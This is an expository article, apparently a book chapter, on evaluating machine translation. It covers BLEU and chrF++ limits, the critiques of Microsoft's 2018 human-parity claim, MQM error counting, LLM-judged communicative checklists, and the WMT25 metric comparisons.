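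BLEU scores against the paraphrases were only about a third as high, but they agreed better with human ratings. The rank correlation across the 22 systems rose from 0.72 to 0.79, so BLEU put about 90% of system pairs in the same order as the human ranking, up from 86%. The difference was clearer among the best systems. Facebook's system, which people had ranked first, came sixth of the top seven when scored against the official reference and first when scored against the paraphrase. chrF and several other metrics also agreed better with human ratings when they used the paraphrases.

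Freitag and colleagues then took three systems of their own. One had learned only from parallel text. Another used a second model to rewrite its output in more natural German. The third had extra training on back-translations. A machine had translated ordinary German text into English, and the system learned to produce the original German from that translation.

| System | Human rating (0–100) | BLEU, official reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
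|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel text only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With rewriting | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

With the official reference, the system that people liked least scores highest. The paraphrase ranks the three systems correctly, but by margins of 0.2 points, and a random order would be right one time in six. The table is stronger evidence that the official reference misleads than that the paraphrase can reliably rank systems with close scores.

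The matches help to explain this. For Facebook's system, the four-item run that most often matched the official reference was ", sagte er ." ("he said", with its punctuation), which matched 28 times. Against the paraphrase, the most common matches were phrases like "Erdbeben der Stärke 7,5" ("7.5 magnitude earthquake"), which occurred three times and contain some of the news.

Two other results contradicted common beliefs. Raters judged the paraphrases slightly less accurate than the official references, 81.8 against 85.3 out of 100, even though the paraphrases worked better as references for scoring. Freitag and colleagues suspect that some of this gap arose because raters find a translation easier to check when it follows the source word order. Using two standard references together gave a correlation of 0.75, no better than using the new one alone, presumably because both translators wrote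 translationese. Like Callison-Burch and colleagues fourteen years before, Freitag and colleagues wondered how many good ideas the field had discarded because of BLEU scores.

### Where string overlap stands in 2025 and 2026

For languages with plenty of data, researchers have largely moved from BLEU to neural metrics. *Nsanku* (2026), an evaluation of language models on Ghanaian languages, notes that BLEU ranked near the bottom in WMT's 2022 comparison of metrics. It still reports BLEU so that readers can compare its results with earlier work, and adds chrF because the languages have complex word forms.

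The newer metrics are hard to extend to small languages because they rely on an encoder, a network already trained on text in many languages, which may not have been trained on the language in question. Fongbe, a language of Benin, is not among the 100 languages of the widely used encoder XLM-RoBERTa, as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) notes. chrF++ needs no training, only a reference. According to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the organisers of WMT 2025 used chrF++ alone in their automatic ranking for Bhojpuri and Maasai because nobody knew whether their other metrics were reliable for those languages. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) also uses chrF++ as its main metric because it agrees with human judgments better than BLEU does, citing Lavie (2025), *Findings of the WMT25 Shared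 Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*.

*Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) justifies using BLEU and chrF++ together on the grounds that people are probably already using translation tools in low-resource languages, so the tools need to be evaluated now, even though better metrics would be welcome. This is reasonable as long as readers know how little a given score may mean. The paper warns that BLEU scores are not fully comparable between languages.

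References can also be unusable. In the Fongbe data, one reference for an English sentence was romanised Chinese, and another was a string of garbled characters. A perfect Fongbe translation would have scored close to zero against either. Rankings of systems may still hold with some bad references, since every system is scored against the same ones, but the scores themselves are hard to interpret.

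*Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages in the Prompt* (2026) goes further and does not use its BLEU and chrF++ scores as evidence. The only reference was a free literary translation, so a high score would mainly show agreement with that translator's wording. An appendix still reports the scores, along with a check that more papers could adopt. The check pairs each reference with the wrong sentence and computes chrF++ on the mismatched pairs. This gives a floor, which is the score text can get just for being in the right language. The floor was 11.5 out of 100 for English and between 9.3 and 10.8 for the Uralic languages. Translations from Komi-Zyrian, one of the Uralic languages, scored 25.3, of which the floor accounts for nearly half.

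Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, avoided the problem of free translation by inventing pairs of languages with formal grammars that generate the correct translation of each sentence. They gave language models the grammar and a sentence to translate. With the largest Latin-script grammar, which had about 8,000 rules, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 21% of the sentences exactly right, but its output scored 0.72 on BLEU and 0.84 on chrF++. When the target language used Hebrew letters with vowel marks, GPT-5 got no sentences exactly right with a grammar of any size, but its chrF++ scores still ranged from 0.30 to 0.50.

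Exact match is a harsh standard because it counts a long sentence with one wrong word as a complete failure, while a reader might give it some credit. But the most common type of error Petty and colleagues found in GPT-5's output was a real word in the target language with the wrong meaning, as in candidate A. If nobody on the research team can read the language, the team can't tell from a chrF++ of 0.84 whether the sentences are nearly right or say the opposite of what happened.

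A biased score can still be used if a small number of human ratings correct it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) adapts a statistical method for this. Suppose a metric puts system 1 ahead of system 2 by 3 points over 10,000 sentences. On another 200 sentences that people have also rated, the metric puts system 1 ahead by 4 points, while people put it ahead by only 1. If both use the same scale, the metric has overstated the lead by 3 points, and the corrected estimate is no difference between the systems. (The full method also adjusts how much weight the metric gets.) The correction removes the bias whatever the metric is, and a better metric only reduces the number of ratings needed. With many unrated sentences, the fraction of ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the metric's score differences and people's, so a correlation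 of 0.5 saves about a quarter of them. BLEU or chrF++ could be used this way even where neither is reliable enough alone, but the evaluator would still have to find some people who can read the language.

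## The 2018 claim of human parity: people as the measure

Correcting a metric with human ratings only helps if the ratings are sound. Researchers began asking people for ratings because they couldn't measure meaning directly. In *Some Psychological Methods for Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, Miller and Beebe-Center (1956) thought the ideal measure would be how exactly a translation preserves the meaning of the source. Since meaning had no accepted definition, they suggested more modest methods, such as asking several competent judges. In 2018, Microsoft used such ratings to argue that its system translated Chinese news as well as professionals did. Critics had the same translations rated again, changing who the raters were and how much text they saw, and reached the opposite conclusion.

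### Rating scales before 2018

The committee that wrote the ALPAC report thought a translation should be good enough for whoever had asked for it. But in the 1960s the US government had no reliable way to measure quality, so one of the committee's members, the psychologist John Carroll, ran an experiment. *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (Carroll, 1966) describes how he compared three human and three machine translations of passages from a Russian work on cybernetics. Raters read single sentences from the different translations, mixed together in random order. For intelligibility, they judged on a nine-point scale how clear the English was, without seeing the original. For fidelity, Carroll used an indirect measure, informativeness. Raters read the translated sentence, then the original, and judged how much the original added to what they already understood. A translation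 scored worse the more the original added. Raters who didn't know Russian were given a careful English translation in place of the original.

Carroll treated the two qualities as independent, though he expected an accurate translation to be unclear only where the original was itself hard to understand (ALPAC, 1966). DARPA's evaluations of the 1990s added a comprehension test to the ratings of adequacy and fluency, in which readers answered multiple-choice questions (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994, *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*).

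Raters still have a lot to decide for themselves. Judges commonly mark each translation as acceptable or not. Carter, Becket and colleagues report in *Translation Methodology in the Spoken Language Translator* that some judges rejected a translation over one word that could have been better, while others accepted anything that gave the rough meaning, however bad the grammar. They replaced the yes-or-no question with seven categories, based on distinctions that judges had made in practice.

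### Microsoft's evaluation

Microsoft announced in March 2018 that its system had reached "human parity" in translating news from Chinese to English. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) first defined parity intuitively, as when a bilingual person judges a machine's translation to be as good as a human one. For the test they used a statistical definition, by which a machine has reached parity if raters' scores for its translations do not differ significantly from their scores for human translations of the same test set. They added that a system at parity can still make mistakes, and that the result might not hold for other languages or subjects.

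Hassan and colleagues used WMT's 2017 test set of 2,001 Chinese sentences from news articles. They thought WMT's English translations were poor, so they ordered new ones from a translation company and told the translators not to use online translation tools. For the evaluation, they used Direct Assessment, which WMT had adopted in 2017. A bilingual crowd worker sees a source sentence and one translation, and moves a slider between 0 and 100 to show how accurately the translation conveys the meaning. To allow for harsh and lenient raters, the evaluators subtract each rater's average from that rater's scores and divide the results by the rater's standard deviation. They also include deliberately damaged translations and exclude raters who fail to notice them.

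| Translation | Average score | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 | 0.237 |
| New human translation | 68.5 | 0.220 |
| Google output corrected by people | 67.3 | 0.141 |
| Sogou, the best system at WMT 2017 | 62.3 | −0.094 |
| WMT's human translation | 62.1 | −0.115 |
| Microsoft's public system | 56.0 | −0.398 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 | −0.468 |

Each translation had at least 1,827 ratings. The top two did not differ significantly from each other, but both were significantly better than the rest. BLEU would have given a very different ranking. With WMT's human translation as the reference, Google Translate scored 33.6 and Microsoft's best system 28.1, although raters had put Google last. Google's higher score may be because people hired to write references often start from online machine translation, as Hassan and colleagues had noticed.

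The table combines three rounds in which nearly the same raters rated the same sample of sentences. The machine came first in one round and the human translation in the other two. Hassan and colleagues also ran one round on each of three other samples. The human translation scored higher than every Microsoft system in all three, leading the best of them by 0.01, 0.10 and 0.08 standard deviations. None of these leads was significant. Hassan and colleagues chose not to combine ratings across samples because that could distort the standardised scores. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means the published headline result comes from the sample on which the machine did best.

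### Single sentences and whole articles

Microsoft's raters, like Carroll's, saw single sentences in random order. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) suspected this hid some of the machine's errors. They hired professional translators with an average of 13.7 years of experience and showed them Microsoft's translation and the new human one side by side, without saying which was which. Four translators who could also see the Chinese chose the version that better expressed its meaning. Four others saw only the two translations and chose the better English. Both groups judged single sentences and whole articles, all originally written in Chinese.

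| What raters judged | Preferred human | Tie | Preferred machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 41.4% | 9.1% | 49.5% |
| Meaning, whole articles | 52.0% | 11.0% | 37.0% |
| English, single sentences | 51.0% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| English, whole articles | 49.5% | 28.5% | 22.0% |

The machine's lead on the meaning of single sentences could easily be chance. If raters had no real preference, they would produce a gap at least that large about 24% of the time. The human translation's leads in the other three rows were all significant. The change between the first two rows is also unlikely to be chance. Comparing them directly, without the ties, gives a probability of about 1%, if we treat the ratings as independent. (They weren't quite, since two raters judged each text.)

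One article was about an app that the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. Microsoft's system translated the name as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different sentences. It translated each sentence separately, so it had no way to keep the name consistent. Someone who reads only one of these sentences has little reason to object to the name.

Microsoft had asked its raters only about meaning. Professionals preferred the human translator's English even in single sentences, so Microsoft would probably have found a difference if it had also asked about fluency. This preference surprised Läubli and colleagues, because neural systems were supposed to be especially fluent. They suggest that the machine's more literal translations may have looked better to raters who could see the Chinese text, most of whom were native Chinese speakers.

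Another problem with Microsoft's definition of parity is that a system can meet it more easily when there is less evidence. Suppose raters really prefer the human translation 55% of the time, leaving out ties. With 100 ratings, a standard test at the 5% level would detect this preference only about one time in seven, and the evaluators could announce parity the other six times. With 1,000 ratings, the test would detect it nearly nine times in ten. To show that two translations are about equally good, evaluators have to decide in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then collect enough ratings to rule out a larger one. Microsoft collected many ratings but set no such limit. Läubli and colleagues note that "parity" suggests evidence of equality, which the definition does not require.

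The same caution applies to their own result for single sentences. Of the ratings that weren't ties, 45.5% favoured the human translation, with a 95% confidence interval from about 38% to 53%. That range is compatible with a clear preference for the machine or a slight one for the human, so the result doesn't show that the two were equally accurate.

### Source text that began as English

WMT had made its test set by translating news in both directions, so half of the 2,001 Chinese sentences were translations from English. Microsoft's system and its human translators were translating these sentences back into English. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, expected them to be easier for a machine, because translators tend to simplify. The translated Chinese had a less varied vocabulary, which supports this. In two samples of about 22,000 words, the number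 of different words divided by the total was 0.171 for the translated Chinese and 0.193 for the original Chinese.

Toral and colleagues asked five bilingual raters to rank the human, Microsoft and Google translations of each sentence in 49 articles. The raters could see the sentences before and after each one. Toral and colleagues then turned the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a method for rating players from game results.

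| Original language of the article | Human | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.94 | 1.20 | −3.14 |
| English | 0.77 | 1.06 | −1.83 |

The human translation's lead on originally Chinese articles was significant, and Microsoft's lead on originally English ones was not. Only eight of the articles were originally English, so their subjects may explain some of the difference. But Toral and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed Microsoft's ratings. The human translation led by about 5 points out of 100 on sentences originally written in Chinese, but had no lead on those originally written in English. The 5-point lead was not quite significant in a model of all the ratings (p = 0.06), but was significant in a model of the originally Chinese sentences alone. This is the most damaging result for Microsoft's claim because the reanalysis keeps Microsoft's raters,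 its use of single sentences and its definition of parity, and changes only which sentences are counted.

Some of the human translations were also bad. One headline, originally in English, read "An open, industrial loft in DTLA gets a cozy makeover" (DTLA is downtown Los Angeles). WMT's Chinese version had a grammatical error, and Microsoft's human translator translated it back into English as "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA". The machine wrote that the "open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover", which is better, and both professional translators in the study ranked it higher. Toral and colleagues suspect that the human translators were inexperienced or had lightly corrected a machine translation.

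Two of the five raters were professional translators and three were language-technology researchers. On originally Chinese text, the human translation led Microsoft's by 1.05 among the professionals and by 0.38 among the researchers, whose preference was not significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.25 compared with 0.13 for the researchers, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Both values are low, and two professionals are too few to say much about professionals in general.

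For a follow-up, the two groups of critics together ordered another human translation from a different company, which had a native English speaker revise it (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*). One of the researchers then looked for errors in 150 sentences from each version without knowing which was which. Microsoft's machine translation had errors in 118 sentences, the first human translation in 81, and the revised one in 103. The reviser seems to have cut content to make the English smoother, because 62 of the revised sentences were missing part of the meaning, compared with 34 of the machine's.

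Professional raters judging whole articles for accuracy preferred the first human translation to the revised one by 64% to 27%. They did not significantly prefer the revised one to the machine's, at 50% to 41%. So an evaluation that followed the critics' advice on raters, context and source text could still have found "parity" in accuracy if it had used the revised translation. It would not have found parity in fluency, where raters preferred the revised translation to the machine's by 61% to 18%.

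All of this evidence comes from one language pair, one kind of text and a handful of raters, as Läubli and colleagues acknowledge. A larger test by WMT suggests the same conclusion. In 2018, its raters scored a system for English to Czech significantly above the human translation. In 2019, WMT used only text originally written in the source language and let raters see the surrounding document, and they scored the human translation significantly above the same system.

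### Counting errors with MQM

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), raters mark the errors in a translation, and a formula turns the marks into a score. The marks show what was wrong with the translation, which a score of 69 out of 100 alone does not. EU research projects developed MQM between 2012 and 2018 as a general framework in which each user chooses the categories and weights. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard version for machine translation research.

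Their raters read a translation alongside its source, with the whole document available, and highlight up to five errors in each segment, which is usually a sentence. They give each error a category:

- Accuracy includes mistranslations, omissions, additions and words left in the source language.
- Fluency includes grammar, spelling, punctuation and the wrong level of formality.
- Terminology, style and local conventions (such as date and currency formats) have their own categories.

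They also rate its severity. A major error could mislead or confuse readers, or is in a prominent place. A minor error is noticeable but wouldn't mislead anyone. A neutral mark records a preference and carries no penalty.

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |

A segment's score is the sum of its points, averaged over raters, so lower is better. For the road notice about a bridge closed to trucks until Monday, the translation "The bridge is closed to trucks until Sunday" has one major mistranslation and scores 5. "Bridge he is closed at the trucks until Monday" has a missing article, an extra pronoun and a wrong preposition. If a rater marks all three as minor, it scores 3 and beats the fluent translation with the wrong day. If the rater thinks the pronoun could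 confuse a driver and marks it as major, it scores 7 and ranks below the fluent translation.

The order would also reverse if a major error counted for 2 points. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it gave a stable ranking that still separated the systems well. They did not base the weight on how much harm each kind of error does to readers.

Professional translators applied MQM to translations from WMT 2020, with three raters for every segment. Crowd workers and a different group of professionals also rated the same translations on a simple scale from 0 to 6, so that the effect of the method could be separated from the effect of the raters. The table shows how six of the ten English-to-German translations ranked under each method. The paraphrase is one of the deliberately reworded references from the earlier study of BLEU.

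| Translation | WMT's ratings | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM | MQM points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.02 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2.25 |
| Online-A | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.99 |

WMT's raters, a mix of researchers and translators, had ranked the paraphrase last. Under MQM it was better than every machine translation, though still worse than the ordinary human ones. For Chinese to English, WMT's crowd workers had ranked one human translation last of nine, but under MQM that translation had 3.62 error points, fewer than the best machine's 5.03.

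The professionals who used the simple scale also ranked every human translation first, in both language pairs. Much of the change in ranking therefore seems to come from the choice of raters, although the professionals also gave three ratings per segment and the crowd gave only one. MQM mostly widened the gaps. It may also make it harder to penalise a translation just for being free, because the rater has to mark particular words as wrong.

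Freitag and colleagues call their MQM scores a "platinum standard" and judge the other methods by how well they agree with it, which assumes that MQM is right. MQM's agreement with a separate group of professionals supports its ranking of whole systems, but the two methods agreed only moderately on individual segments, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. Raters' severity also differed from the average by up to about 20% for German and 30% for Chinese. A reliable ranking took an estimated 951 ratings per system for German and 3,720 for Chinese.

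If MQM is the better standard, researchers had been choosing metrics on poor evidence. Almost all the automatic metrics agreed with MQM better than WMT's own human ratings did, and for Chinese to English, WMT's ranking was partly the reverse of MQM's. In 2021, Freitag and colleagues concluded that machine translation was still far from human parity. WMT has since adopted Error Span Annotation, in which raters mark errors and then give an overall score. By 2025, some machine translations ranked above human ones.

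### Judging by use

A professional who counts errors still has to guess how they would affect readers. Evaluators can instead test what readers can do with a translation. Asked when trucks can cross the bridge, someone who has read that it is closed until Sunday will answer incorrectly, while someone who has read the clumsy version will probably get it right. In another method, which Freitag and colleagues mention, evaluators delete words from a reference translation and ask readers to fill the gaps using the machine translation as a hint. Both tests measure how much information gets through, so neither would reveal the problem with a translation that conveys every fact but insults the reader.

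*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, September 2026) proposed a test for this kind of failure. Its approach is close to skopos theory, which judges a translation by its purpose. The test uses 5,624 exchanges from film and television subtitles in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean, covering all 12 directions between the four languages. For each exchange, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a description of the situation and a checklist of about 16 yes-or-no questions. The questions cover meaning, whether the speaker's intention and tone come across, and social fit, such as whether the Korean is polite enough. A system translates the line, a language model replies as the other person, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then answers the checklist. The system's score is the average share of questions it passes.

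Gemini 3.1 Pro had a pass rate of 89.8%, the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 76.7%, and Tiny Aya, a small open model, 44.1%. All ten systems did best on questions about meaning, worse on intention and worst on social fit. In Korean, the average pass rates were 83%, 67% and 56% respectively. Most of the language models beat specialised translation systems such as Google Translate, but the comparison was uneven because many of the questions depend on the situation, and only the language models received a description of it.

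Existing metrics were poor predictors of which translations by the strongest systems would pass. Haznitrama and Oh compared four metrics with the checklist results for Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations. Of the quarter that each metric rated highest, 10% to 12% passed no more than 60% of their checklist, while 62% to 70% of the quarter it rated lowest passed at least 90%. They conclude that the checklists catch failures that the metrics miss, though errors in the checklists or the judging would also weaken the agreement between the two. In one example, an Indonesian speaker remarks that nobody can change the past. Google Translate's Korean version was accurate but too cold for the situation. The translation passed only 2 of 23 questions, which suggests that it failed several of them for the same fault.

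The instructions also made a large difference. On a harder set of exchanges, seven language models passed 36% when asked for a direct translation, 40% when also told the situation, 49% with a specification of purpose, audience and style, and 51% with notes on the two cultures as well. This is some evidence that a translator needs to know the purpose of the translation. But Gemini had used the same cultural notes to write the checklists, so a system given the notes also had some information about what the checklists covered.

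Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the checklists, judged the answers and came first, so Haznitrama and Oh checked whether it favoured its own translations. It did not, compared with two judges from other companies, but the check did not cover its writing of the questions. The researchers also reversed the wording of questions so that the right answer changed from yes to no. Gemini's accuracy fell by 6 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another candidate judge, fell by 58 points, apparently because it tended to answer yes whatever the question.

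How the questions are written can matter more than the difference between two systems. In a small follow-up, Haznitrama and Oh used their checklists for longer conversations to score the opening lines of conversations, and the scores were 22 to 24 points higher than with the original checklists for those lines.

No one used any of these translations for a real task. Haznitrama and Oh asked people to check the judge, Gemini, but could not find raters fluent in both languages for all 12 directions. They instead used native speakers of the target language, who answered without seeing the source. These raters agreed with Gemini on 75% of the questions, about as often as they agreed with one another. When they disagreed with Gemini, the raters were usually more lenient. Adjusting all the scores to match their answers would raise the averages for Bengali, Indonesian and Korean by 12 to 19 points.

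## The 2025 WMT evaluation: trained metrics and language models as judges

Because professional ratings are expensive and BLEU often misjudges free translations, researchers began around 2020 to train neural networks to predict the ratings people would give. More recently, they have used general-purpose language models to rate translations. In 2025, WMT used both kinds of metric to rank the systems in its yearly comparison, then had people rate the most promising ones. The human raters mostly disagreed with the metrics about which system was best.

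### How a trained metric works

COMET, one of the most widely used trained metrics, uses an encoder already trained on text in about 100 languages. The encoder turns text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists, even in different languages. To score a translation, COMET encodes the source, the translation and the reference separately. It then compares the translation's list with the other two, and a small second network turns the comparison into a score. "The panel turned down the plan" can therefore score well against "The committee rejected the proposal", although the two sentences share only the word "the".

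The second network learns to score translations from past examples that people have rated. For each example, the training program computes a score, compares it with the human rating, and slightly adjusts the networks to reduce the difference. Lavie and colleagues explain that the 2022 version, COMET-22, learned mainly from ratings that WMT collected from 2017 to 2019. Those ratings came from the 0–100 slider method that Microsoft also used for its parity claim. If the raters undervalued free translations, a metric trained on their ratings will probably do the same.

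CometKiwi is a version of COMET that needs no reference. xCOMET also marks error spans and their severity. Google's MetricX encodes the texts together instead of separately. Its 2025 version, built on Google's Gemma 3 language model, was trained on both slider ratings and MQM error scores. Because these use different scales, each training example includes a label for its score type.

### Asking a language model for a score

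GEMBA, which Kocmi and Federmann proposed in 2023, needs no training on ratings. A program inserts the source, the translation and the language names into fixed instructions, sends them to a language model such as GPT-4.1, and reads the score from the reply. In 2025, WMT used a version called GEMBA-ESA, based on the method its human annotators followed that year. The instructions name the target language because some metrics can give a good score to fluent text in the wrong language.

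The prompt can be very simple. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, tried many prompts and chose one in which they asked only for a score, without a list of errors or reasons. On English–Chinese data from WMT 2025, the resulting scores separated good translations from bad ones better than those from CometKiwi and xCOMET did, though they had used part of the same data to choose the prompt.

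### Measuring agreement with people

Suppose people give four systems average scores of 90, 85, 80 and 60, and a metric gives them 0.84, 0.86, 0.80 and 0.71. Four systems make six pairs, and the metric puts five of them in the same order as people do. Kendall's tau, a common rank correlation, is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Here it is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in the same order, is 5/6, or 0.83.

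Both measures count a reversed pair as a full mistake, even if the two systems are so close that people could hardly separate them. WMT now uses soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which gives partial credit in such cases. For each pair of systems, evaluators compute one p-value from the human ratings and another from the metric's scores. A value near 0 is strong evidence that system 1 is better, a value near 1 is strong evidence that system 2 is better, and 0.5 favours neither. The metric's credit for the pair is 1 minus the absolute difference between the two values. If the human ratings give 0.4 and the metric's scores give 0.6, the metric gets 0.8, even though its scores favour the other system. If the values are 0.01 and 0.99, it gets only 0.02. SPA is the average credit over all pairs.

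A metric can rank systems well and still be unreliable on single passages, because its errors average out over a long test. Segment-level accuracy therefore compares pairs of translations of the same passage. Suppose people score three translations of a paragraph 90, 90 and 60, and a metric gives them 0.82, 0.81 and 0.74. The metric correctly puts the third translation below the other two, but it separates the two that people scored equally, so its accuracy is 2/3. Trained metrics almost never produce exact ties, so WMT treats small differences as ties and chooses the cut-off that gives each metric its highest accuracy. A cut-off of 0.02 would raise the accuracy to 3/3. A cut-off can add ties but can't remove them, so a language model that gives all three translations 85 has an accuracy of 1/3 at any cut-off.

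These measures all give a metric a better result when its scores match human ratings more closely. Gao and colleagues propose ranking metrics by how much they reduce the number of human ratings needed when an evaluator uses a sample of ratings to correct the metrics' scores. A metric that consistently scored the worse translation higher would do well on that measure, because the evaluator could correct for the reversal.

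### Sixty systems and harder texts

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems and 30 language pairs, with human evaluation for about half the pairs. Research teams and companies submitted 36 of the systems. The organisers added the other 24, mostly language models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The best systems had become too good for ordinary test texts, so the organisers looked for harder ones. They used a network that predicts how well systems will translate a text from the source alone, and kept the most difficult news articles, social media threads and video transcripts. The English news consisted of opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than event reports. The organisers had too little fiction to select by difficulty, so they used two chapters of an amateur story published online in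 April 2025. Every text was originally written in the source language, which avoids the main flaw in Microsoft's test. Systems received whole documents, divided into segments of about 100 words.

People could not rate every translation, so the organisers used an automatic ranking, AutoRank, to choose about 18 systems per language pair for human evaluation. For most pairs, AutoRank rescaled and averaged the GEMBA-ESA scores from two language models (GPT-4.1 and Command A) and the scores from MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi.

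For all but two of the language pairs, annotators then used Error Span Annotation (ESA):

1. The annotator reads the source and one translation of it, with the surrounding document in view.
2. They highlight each error and mark it as minor or major. A minor error is a matter of style, grammar or word choice, while a major one changes the meaning significantly or makes it hard to understand. If the translation leaves something out, they mark a special tag for missing text.
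3. They give the segment a score from 0 to 100. The instructions describe 0 as nonsense, 33 as flawed, 66 as good with small issues, and 100 as perfect.

Unlike in MQM, annotators don't sort errors into categories, and they choose the score themselves instead of having a formula calculate it from the errors. An annotator who finds "Sunday" in place of Monday on the bridge notice decides how much to lower the score. Marking the errors first is supposed to make the scores more consistent. WMT collected two annotations of each translation, and spent its budget on the half of the segments that the systems had translated most differently.

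Many of the annotators were professional translators or linguists, but a crowdsourcing company supplied experienced bilingual workers for six languages. Agreement varied widely between languages. On a small set that every annotator for a language rated, the correlation between annotators was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, 0.28 for Japanese and 0.17 for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs. A group contains systems that a statistical test could not clearly separate. Human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 pairs that had them. The table shows some of the results for translation from English.

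| Target language | Human translation | Best system | Rank of human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 1 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 1 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 1 |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 3–4 |
| Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 6 |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 9–11 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 11–13 |

Scores for different languages aren't comparable, because each language had its own annotators and its own selection of systems. Several agencies produced the human translations, so their quality probably varied too.

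For Maasai, the best system scored 9.8 out of 100 and the human translation 9.6. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that machine translation into Maasai is largely unusable. They may well be right, but these ratings are weak evidence. Either the agency's translation was terrible or the annotators' scores were unreliable, and a correlation of 0.17 makes it hard to rule out unreliable scores.

### Optimising against a metric

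AutoRank ranked a small system called Shy-hunyuan-MT first for every human-evaluated language pair except one. Human annotators placed it fifth for Icelandic and between eighth and twelfth for Japanese. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that AutoRank ranked it higher than the annotators did because its developers had trained it to score well on a larger version of xCOMET and on GEMBA, and AutoRank included metrics closely related to both. It was still the best of the small open systems in ten language pairs.

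Developers can also use a metric after training. The system produces many candidate translations of each passage and outputs the one that a reference-free metric scores highest. In a related method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, the metric compares each candidate with all the others, and the system outputs the one most like the rest. Both methods can improve translations, but they also inflate the metric's score for the result. Suppose a system produces 16 candidates that all deserve 80 points, and the metric's scores for them are normally distributed around 80 with a standard deviation of 5. The highest score will be about 89 on average. A system that output a random candidate would translate just as well but score about 80 on average.

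Scoring the output with a different metric helps only if that metric makes different mistakes. Many trained metrics use the same encoder and learn from the same WMT ratings, so they often overrate the same translations.

For Cohere's language model Command A, human scores supported these gains in Czech but not in Egyptian Arabic. Cohere also entered a version trained further for translation, which used minimum Bayes risk decoding. For Czech, this version's AutoRank improved from 8.8 to 3.6, where 1 is best, and its human score rose from 76.4 to 82.6. For Egyptian Arabic, its AutoRank improved from 8.6 to 4.1, but its human score fell from 74.0 to 34.6. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, which probably explains most of the fall. The metrics did not penalise this error enough.

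The organisers had expected problems like these. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, they warned that the automatic results were biased towards systems that use a metric to choose among candidate translations, and said that human ratings would replace the ranking. They released it early only to help teams write their papers. Another reason for caution was that researchers had mostly tested the metrics on single sentences, whereas here they were used to score paragraphs. The video transcripts also contained speech recognition errors, so a system that correctly translated the audio could lose points for departing from the transcript. However, AutoRank remained the official result for systems that no one rated.

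### Which metrics agreed with people

Lavie and colleagues compared 48 metrics with the human ratings. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs for which the metrics had references.

| Metric | What it uses besides the translation | Ranking systems (SPA) | Segment-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | source | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4, prompted | source | 0.833 | 0.352 |
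| GEMBA-v2 | source | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| chrF | reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25, reference version | source and reference | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | source and reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | nothing | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi | source | 0.526 | 0.484 |

Language models were the best at ranking systems. On single segments, the top three metrics were chrF and two that compare the encoded words of the translation and the reference without any training on human ratings. This contradicts results from recent years, when trained metrics did far better than BLEU and chrF. Lavie and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including the harder and longer texts and the wider range of languages, but could not settle on one. The results hardly changed when they replaced SPA with ordinary pairwise accuracy.

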